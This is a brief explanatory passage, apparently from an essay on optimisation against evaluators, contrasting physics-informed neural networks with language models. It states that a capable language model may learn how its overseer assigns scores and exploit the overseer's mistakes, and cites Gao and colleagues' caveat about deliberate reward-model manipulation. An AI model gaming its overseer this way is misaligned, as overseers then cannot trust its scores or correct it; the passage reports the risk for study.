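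A PINN contains no information about the person or program checking it, but a capable language model may learn how its overseer assigns scores and choose responses that exploit the overseer's mistakes. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.
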